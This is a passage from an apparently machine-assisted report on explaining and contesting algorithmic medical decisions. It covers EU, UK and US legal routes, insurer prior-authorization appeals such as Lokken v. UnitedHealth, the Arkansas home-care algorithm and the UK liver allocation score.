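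*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* explores which changes in blood markers would switch a patient's predicted category from cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, to healthy. It limits how far each marker may change, but notes that validating such limits clinically is still an open problem. A better marker may be a sign of recovery, but changing the marker does not in itself remove the scars.

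For a scan, a counterfactual explanation is an altered image that would have changed the classifier's output. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that one could in theory test such an explanation by making the same change to the real object, but nobody can do this to a patient's organs. The smallest change that alters the output may not be visible. Wachter and colleagues observe that the faint alterations researchers use to fool image classifiers are essentially counterfactuals too. An explanation based on such a faint change gives the patient no medical reason for the diagnosis, but it may help her show that the classifier is unstable.

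### When the explanation changes too

A patient can also get a different explanation even when neither she nor the model has changed. Wachter and colleagues describe a law student with a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, for whom a network predicted below-average first-year results. They asked what would have given the student an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, far above the usual American maximum of about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With their recommended measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. A student given only one of these explanations would not know that the choice of measure had determined what it emphasised.

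Chance can also affect the explanation. The search for an explanation starts from random values and may settle on different answers, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times and keep the best. They suggest that the other answers can also be useful, because people may benefit from seeing several ways to reach the result they want. A hospital that ran the search only once per patient might give two patients with identical data different explanations.

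*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, warns that counterfactual explanations can mislead if they hold for only one trained model. The man with a blood pressure of 138 mmHg could receive such an explanation. His clinic's equation would have recommended the drug at 140, but 84 of the 200 rebuilt models would have recommended it at 138. If the clinic tells him that he needed a reading of 140, it should add that this applies to equation 2.1, and that many equally well-made equations would have recommended the drug at 138.

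## Legal rights to explanation, human review and compensation

A hospital may tell a patient how close he was to a decision threshold, but if it doesn't, he needs a right he can enforce. If he was injured, he may also want compensation. European, British and American law all give patients some rights over automated recommendations. These rights depend on who made the final decision, the kind of software used and whether anyone was hurt.

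### Decisions made without a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

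The rules are stricter for health data. The need to provide care usually justifies a hospital's use of such data, but a fully automated decision requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a hospital would need such a law before its software could start emergency treatment by itself.

Article 22 of the GDPR seldom applies in a clinic, because a doctor or nurse usually makes the decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves outputs without reading them, for lack of time, hardly meets this standard. A patient could then argue that the software alone made the decision, but she would need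 evidence, such as a log showing that the doctor opened her file for only three seconds.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted "decision" broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose how it weighted her data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The German court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the banks drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 by saying it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it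 had not calculated.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the ruling applies even where bank staff took part in the decision, because they almost always followed the score. The constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises that the result rested on this factual finding. A patient could use the ruling against an outside company that calculates risk scores if a hospital refuses an operation to nearly everyone with a high score. However, many software suppliers process data only on the hospital's instructions. The hospital is then responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise, and it is less clear that a court would disregard the doctor's part in the decision.

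A high rate of agreement between doctors and a model is also ambiguous evidence in medicine. Doctors might follow a model 98% of the time because they check its recommendations and find few mistakes. If courts relied on the rate alone, improving a model would make doctors' decisions more likely to count as automated. A court would do better to examine whether the doctors had enough time and information to disagree.

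### What an explanation must contain

A person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

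The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. If Article 22 applied to the man with a blood pressure of 138 mmHg, his clinic could probably comply by saying that it would have recommended the drug at 140. The clinic would not have to mention the rebuilt models that recommended the drug at 138, because it never applied them to him. But when a language model's output varies from run to run because it draws its words at random, the draw is part of the procedure actually applied, so a patient could argue that the explanation must mention it.

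In SCHUFA, the CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of error. A patient could also argue, then, that an unstable model is inappropriate if it often gives people like her opposite answers. But both cases concerned credit scores and what the companies had to disclose, and neither tested whether instability makes a procedure inappropriate.

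Other GDPR rights apply even when a doctor made the decision. A patient can obtain a copy of his data, normally within a month, and have mistakes corrected. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that the first copy of a medical record must be free, even if the patient wants it in order to sue. The man with the outdated smoking entry could use these rights to have it corrected and ask for a new calculation. A patient can also claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR causes damage.

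### The AI Act's narrower right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the organisation that used the system must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

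The right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Medical devices are instead classed as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I. A patient therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a scan classifier merely because it is a high-risk medical device. Commentary that describes the right as covering any high-risk system is wrong. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them individually. That is a reasonable goal, but Article 86 doesn't go that far. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also reads the article as limited to Annex III, and adds that the right applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide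 one.

Annex III does include some uses in healthcare. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what it covers.

| What the software does | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours | Covered |
| Assesses applications for healthcare to decide which need an outside examination | Covered, even if a case handler makes the decision |
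| Checks who is eligible for screening and suggests invitations | Covered |
| Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Not covered |
| Prioritises emergency patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis | Covered |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information | Covered, but exempt from the high-risk rules |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | Not covered by the entry on health insurance |

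These examples come from a draft interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that a developer can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved.

The exemption for summaries looks too generous because machine-written summaries changed the medical students' advice in the experiment by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues. The requirement to review the underlying reports would help only if case handlers have time to do it.

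*EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the draft as placing emergency triage software that meets the conditions for high-risk medical devices under Article 6(1) and Annex I. On that reading, a patient could demand an explanation under Article 86 from a hospital whose software sorts patients without assessing them clinically, but not from one whose software also diagnoses them. A patient at the second hospital arguably needs the explanation more. She could argue that Annex III mentions emergency triage systems without excluding medical devices, and that nothing in Article 86 prevents a system from falling under both annexes. The guidelines wouldn't prevent a court from accepting this argument, because they aren't binding on courts.

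The start date is also uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It did not move Article 86, which is in another chapter, so formally the right has applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 an organisation can argue that its software is not yet a "high-risk AI system" and that it owes no explanation.

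The Act's exemption for older systems with an unchanged design also covers the organisations that use them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a council installed software in 2026 to ration home care and never redesigned it, a resident might have to wait until 2030 for an enforceable right to an explanation. Even then, Article 86 would not oblige the council to review the decision or to say how often the software would have given another answer.

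### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a hospital's computer or on the supplier's server. The patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Damage includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a patient who received contradictory advice but was not harmed has no claim.

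A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include tests of how often the software's advice changes between runs, which a patient would otherwise struggle to obtain.

If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient proves that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

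Logs may be lawfully deleted before a patient seeks their disclosure. A patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A manufacturer that had deleted a log after that period could argue that it had not refused to disclose anything.

Whether instability counts as a defect depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect and that the law requires. A patient has the clearest legal argument when the output varies from run to run, because the Medical Device Regulation has a clause on repeatability. If she proved a breach of that clause, the court would presume a defect. But the clause sets no numerical limit, so experts would probably disagree about whether there was a breach.

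A complaint that the advice was dangerous is often stronger than a complaint that it was unstable. A model that sent home every patient with a suspected clot would be plainly defective, even though its advice never varied. Instability can still help prove that the advice was dangerous. If four of ten runs on the same message recommended a same-day visit, the manufacturer can't easily argue that the message contained too little information for safe advice.

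Input instability can support a claim in a similar way. The directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, and typing errors by patients are foreseeable. If a misspelling made the model give worse advice, the supplier could not blame the patient.

Retraining instability is harder to call a defect. The patient was assessed only by the model that the manufacturer sold, and under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. She would have to show that the model itself was unsafe, for example because the manufacturer built it from too few patients' records. A court would also be unlikely to find a defect in a stable, well-calibrated equation that put a man just below the threshold on one reading and just above it on the next, since the expected harm is small.

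*Boston Scientific* (2015) might help a patient when nobody can reconstruct the model run that produced their recommendation. The CJEU held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if its series had an abnormal risk of failure, without proof that the particular device was faulty. A patient could argue by analogy that a model is defective if it gives dangerous advice to similar patients abnormally often. But the ruling relied on the exceptional safety that people with such implants are entitled to expect, so a court might not extend it to software that drafts replies for a nurse.

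A manufacturer might also argue that a recommendation is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. This defence is weaker for medical software, because the harmful advice comes from the way the product works.

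Each EU country had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a patient can't enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay. Countries may also differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, so a claimant has to check the national statute as well as the directive.

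If a doctor's mistake contributed to the injury, the manufacturer must still compensate the patient in full, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. Claims against the hospital usually depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Changes in British law

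The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now use software alone for significant decisions in more circumstances than before, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

This relaxation changes little for patients, because stricter conditions still apply to health data. A fully automated decision that uses such data requires either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

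The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". It also requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using software to evaluate a person). A British patient whose doctor approved an output without reading it can therefore cite the statute, whereas an EU patient has to rely more on guidelines and case law.

Compensation is less certain because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is doubtful whether this includes software supplied over the internet.

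### American rules on discrimination and independent review

American federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation or human review of a clinical recommendation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or other covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

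A model that changes its advice equally often for everyone does not discriminate, so Section 1557 doesn't prohibit its instability. Section 1557 becomes relevant if the changes are worse for one group, as they were for women in the 2025 experiment by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues. The duty to identify risky tools might not cover such a model, because that duty concerns inputs that measure sex, and a language model can pick up clues to sex from writing style. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

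A patient can complain to the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services, usually within 180 days. The office can investigate and require a hospital to change its practices, but it does not hear appeals of individual treatment decisions.

The FDA's condition that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation also gives patients no direct right. It only helps determine which software counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images is a device whether or not it meets the condition. Other software that fails the condition is not illegal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

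Language models make it unclear what the "basis" of a recommendation is. In the swollen calf case, the nurse could read the patient's message and the leaflet on muscle strain, and see that the leaflet might not fit. She could not find out why the model had advised rest at home when it would recommend a visit in four of the next ten runs. If the basis means the medical facts and guidance, the software might satisfy the rule. If it also includes how the model got from those facts to that particular reply, software that samples its words at random could hardly ever satisfy it. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better because a nurse who can judge the facts herself doesn't have to rely on the model, although a single confident reply gives her little reason to look at them closely.

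American patients can get copies of the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days, and can ask for corrections. To get compensation, they usually have to sue under state law, either the clinician or hospital for malpractice or the manufacturer for a defective product. State courts disagree about whether software is a product. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but most AI devices reach the market through a lighter procedure that generally leaves such claims open.

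### One patient under EU and American law

Suppose the man with the swollen calf sends his message in May 2028, and this time the nurse forwards the model's first reply, which advises rest and ice. Four days later a clot reaches his lungs and leaves him permanently short of breath. The supplier first sold the software in early 2027. The advice line has kept a full record, including the ten further runs, four of which recommended seeing a clinician that day.

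| Route | What he can get | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU: access to data | His message, the reply and other data about him | The advice line may dispute that the further runs are his personal data |
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Human review and an explanation, if the nurse's role was a token one | It probably doesn't apply if she read the draft and could change it |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | Probably nothing | The software assesses symptoms, so it is likely to be a medical device, and it was on sale before December 2027 |
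| EU: product liability | Disclosure of the supplier's tests, and compensation | He must show a defect and a causal link, with help from the presumptions |
| US: access to records | The records used to decide his care | A log kept separately may lead to a dispute |
| US: Section 1557 | An investigation, if he has evidence of discrimination | Random variation alone is not discrimination |
| US: FDA condition | Possible action by the agency against the software | It gives him neither a review nor compensation |
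| US: malpractice or product claim | Disclosure during the lawsuit, and compensation | He needs expert evidence, and the law varies by state |

In the EU, product liability is his best route against the supplier. The test for causation is whether he would have avoided the injury if the software had reliably told people with one swollen leg to see a clinician. The supplier might argue that its software wasn't the cause because another run would probably have given the same advice, but that only compares the software with itself. He would still have to persuade the court that a visit that day would probably have prevented the injury, or rely on a presumption that it would have.

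In the US, his simplest claim may be against the organisation that runs the advice line. His lawyer could argue that a competent nurse would have suspected a clot whatever the model recommended. The ten runs would then matter less than the words "a bit swolen" in his message. The runs would be more useful in a claim against the supplier, because many states expect a claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. An expert could propose software that repeats each question and alerts the nurse when the answers differ.

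If the clot had dissolved without harming him, he would have no injury to claim for in either system. He could still obtain his records and complain, but doing so would not have got him an ultrasound scan on the evening he wrote.

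## Appeals against coverage and allocation algorithms

Americans can appeal an insurer's refusal to pay for care without having been injured or knowing whether software influenced it. Coverage is therefore one of the few areas where patients contest decisions in large numbers. Insurers seldom disclose which refusals began with a model's output, so published figures mix automated and manual decisions.

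### How an appeal works

Most of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. These insurers often demand prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get their approval before treating the patient. If the insurer refuses, the appeal can go through five stages:

1. The insurer reconsiders, using someone who did not make the first decision. It normally has 30 days, or 72 hours if waiting could endanger the patient.
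2. If the insurer upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer.
3. The patient can then go to an administrative law judge, if enough money is at stake.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's decision.
5. A federal court can hear the case if the amount exceeds a higher minimum.

A faster procedure applies when an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay. The patient gets at least two days' notice and can appeal to an outside review organisation, normally by noon on the day before coverage ends. If she stays and loses the appeal, she pays for the days after coverage ended. Most other private health plans offer an internal appeal followed by an external review that binds the insurer.

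The reviewer asks whether the patient qualifies for the care, so a patient can win without seeing the algorithm. A woman recovering from a hip fracture needs her therapist's notes more than the software's source code. But a successful appeal covers only her own care. The reviewer doesn't have to find out why the model predicted 17 days of care, or whether it would have predicted 24 if a nurse had answered one question differently.

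### Rules that require individual judgement

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) summarises a federal rule that has governed Medicare Advantage coverage since 2024. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or check that a service is medically necessary. They must also consider the individual's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but an insurer cannot end the care based on that prediction alone.

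California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar conditions for state-regulated health plans. Software must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and must not rely solely on group data. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. State regulators can inspect the software.

According to Mondaq, other states word their laws differently. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm's determination. Arizona requires clinical staff to review each prior authorization denial individually and medical directors to exercise independent judgement. Arizona's wording is stronger, because an insurer could arguably satisfy a ban on "solely" automated denials by having a doctor approve the software's answer after a few seconds.

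These state laws leave large gaps. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and many large employers' plans are also exempt from state insurance law. Norman and Tahir report that the Trump administration is trying to override state regulation of AI more generally.

Software can still influence denials when a human has to make each one. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care*, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer says that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals, replies that the software approves simple requests and sends the rest to a clinician, so it determines which patients risk a denial. If a small change in wording led the software to send a request to a clinician instead of approving it, the clinician would still make any denial, but only that version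 of the request could be denied.

### What reversal rates measure

Patients and their doctors seldom appeal, but they usually win when they do. The table combines figures from KFF and from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published in June 2026. The Medicare Advantage totals include partial denials and partial reversals.

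| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, limited set of services, fiscal year 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The 95% reversal rate covers only the nursing denials that were appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, patients and their doctors appealed about 180 and won about 171. Nobody reviewed the other 820 on appeal. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 17%, if the other 820 denials were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

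People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or a doctor willing to argue it. Suppose 130 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong. If patients appeal 91 of the wrong denials and 20 of the correct ones, and the insurer reverses only the wrong ones, about 11% of denials lead to an appeal and 82% of appeals succeed. Both rates are close to the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024, although only 13% of the denials in this example are wrong.

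That error rate is realistic. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reports that in an earlier investigation, the inspector general's experts examined a sample of denials from June 2019 and judged 13% of the prior authorization denials to be errors. According to KFF, appeals succeeded more than 80% of the time in every year from 2019 to 2024. The expert review is better evidence of how often insurers wrongly refuse care because it sampled denials whether or not anyone had appealed them, although it is old and covers all services together.

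A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. Some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill or go home before the deadline to object. The inspector general was right to treat a 95% reversal rate as grounds for examining the denials that nobody appealed.

Reversal rates also depend on the service and the insurer. According to the American Hospital Association, the inspector general found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 14% to 86%. This variation might reflect inconsistent standards, or differences in patients and reasons for appealing. Separating these explanations would require giving the same cases to several insurers.

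### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and others sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in Minnesota, on behalf of themselves and other members.

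They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to decide when coverage should end. The program estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. According to internal documents cited in the newsletter, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the program's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the documents describe the practice accurately, staff had little room to correct an estimate that was unstable or wrong.

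UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has yet decided who is right.

The complaint also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about two in every 1,000 denials were appealed, and their outcomes provide very little evidence about the other 998. Social media posts have nonetheless described the reversal rate as a "90% error rate".

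The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing denials that naviHealth had issued. But those denials were refusals to admit patients, whereas Lokken's estate objects to the ending of a stay that UnitedHealth had already approved. The inspector general also did not report what part nH Predict played in the denials.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that the company broke this promise, not that nH Predict was inaccurate. Proof that nH Predict was accurate and perfectly repeatable would not by itself defeat their claims.

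That legal theory also limited what they could see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, partly granted their request for evidence. The plaintiffs had to show that each kind of document was relevant, and UnitedHealth had to justify withholding it. The magistrate judge ordered the company to produce:

- documents from 2017 onwards on its handling of claims for skilled nursing care, so that the plaintiffs could compare practice before and after the program arrived
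- documents on how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the names of those who developed it and of the members of the company's AI Review Board, with the board's documents about it
- projected savings on post-acute care, and records of government investigations into the use of AI in these claims
- performance, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommended how much care to cover.

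The company did not have to hand over the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers used the program without being able to rerun Lokken's case or change one of his answers.

Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth obtained an extra month, until 29 April, to produce tens of thousands of documents. The plaintiffs then argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because it did not include the promised review by people. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can prevent customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The U.S. District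 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed this defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

The case is still at an early stage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking to represent all affected members, and a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may have moved, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September. Almost three years after the complaint, no court had decided whether anyone's coverage ended wrongly.

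### Cigna's batches and Medicare's own experiment

A lawsuit against Cigna concerns a simpler system, PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a bill matches the procedure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used it to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the alleged rate at about one claim a second. Few people would hire a lawyer over one unpaid test. Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a California court to let them represent 3 million members, arguing that no other way of handling the case was realistic.

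A fixed comparison of codes gives the same result each time it is run on the same claim, but it can still deny coverage to a patient whose unusual condition justifies an unusual test. Such a patient needs a doctor to read the file, and the plaintiffs say doctors didn't do this.

Traditional Medicare, which has seldom used prior authorization, began a six-year experiment with it in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model covers selected services, including nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that six private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and that a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

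A doctor whose request fails can add documents and resubmit it any number of times. A formal appeal takes longer because the doctor must first provide the service, bill Medicare and wait for a refusal. Few patients will have an expensive implant before Medicare has agreed to pay for it.

The companies earn money from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, as a safeguard. This is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programmes, KFF counted about 72,000 denials and 1,323 successful appeals in 2022. At that rate, a company would lose its payment in fewer than two of every 100 denials.

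The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records about WISeR. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the first 1,000 or so pages show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. This is the group's own interpretation, but Hanson reports that CMS itself wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

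Use of the services also fell. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. An appeal rate wouldn't show this either, since some doctors may have stopped requesting authorization.

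### Arkansas and the hours of home care

Arkansas Medicaid, the state's public insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their assessment answers, with a fixed allowance of hours for each group, and the nurse could no longer adjust the result.

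Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. The state had replaced the nurse's judgement with an algorithm, so this first cut came from a change of method and was not instability in the strict sense.

Small differences in the algorithm's inputs could also change its output sharply. It used about 60 items from the assessment, and Lecher reports that scoring a three instead of a four on a handful of them could reduce Dobbs's care by dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who represented her and others, said that people whose condition had not changed received very different scores when assessors returned. In one case an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been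 amputated.

Those repeat assessments come closest to demonstrating input instability in any of these disputes. However, the patients' lawyer reported them, and he gave no flip rate. The patients he met were probably also those whose scores had changed most.

The lawsuit uncovered two programming errors. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. Both errors were stable, so rerunning the software would not have revealed them.

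In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts for the patients who had sued. It held that they were likely to show that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. They did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate or that a second assessment would have given them more hours. In May 2018, about 16 months after the lawsuit began, a judge struck down the rule for everyone.

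This helped many people who had never appealed, but it did not require the state to adopt a reliable method. Arkansas could introduce another algorithm after giving proper notice. In 2019 it replaced the old assessment with a new one, which led to new complaints from people who lost eligibility.

### Who is offered a liver in the UK

An algorithm that allocates organs cannot say yes to everyone, so a successful challenge by one patient may move another down the list. Since 2018 the UK has offered most livers from deceased donors through a national scheme run by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). For each available liver, a formula estimates how long every suitable patient would survive with it and without it, counting only the next five years:

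benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it

The patient with the largest benefit normally gets the first offer. Before the change, transplant centres had more freedom to choose among their own patients.

The five-year limit can work against young people. Suppose a woman of 30 would live another 40 years with a transplant and three without, while a man of 62 would live another eight years with a transplant and one without. The transplant would give her 37 more years and him seven. Within the five-year limit, however, she gains two years and he gains four, so he gets the liver.

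Madhumita Murgia reported in the *Financial Times* in 2023 on Sarah Meredith, a young woman with cystic fibrosis who was waiting for a liver. Her family objected to how the score treated younger patients and to the fact that her doctors could not change it. In a November 2024 article, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere also blamed the five-year window. They accepted that an allocation system must make trade-offs, but argued that the public should have had more say in this one.

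Attia and other clinicians also argued in *Implausible Algorithm Output in UK Liver Transplantation Allocation Scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023) that the formula gave implausible results for patients with liver cancer. It could predict that a patient would survive longer without a transplant with cancer than without it, which lowered the patient's priority. One possible reason is that cancer patients on past waiting lists often had healthier livers in other respects. A formula based on those patients can overestimate survival for a cancer patient whose liver is less healthy.

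NHSBT defended the scheme by pointing to its overall results. NHSBT researchers reported in 2024 that fewer patients had died while waiting and that survival after transplantation had not fallen. That is a good reason not to return to the old system, but it doesn't answer the complaint about age, because a scheme can save more lives overall and still treat some patients unfairly. NHSBT kept the score in use while its advisory group continued to review it. The five-year window was still in place when Narayanan and colleagues wrote.

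### How the challenges compare

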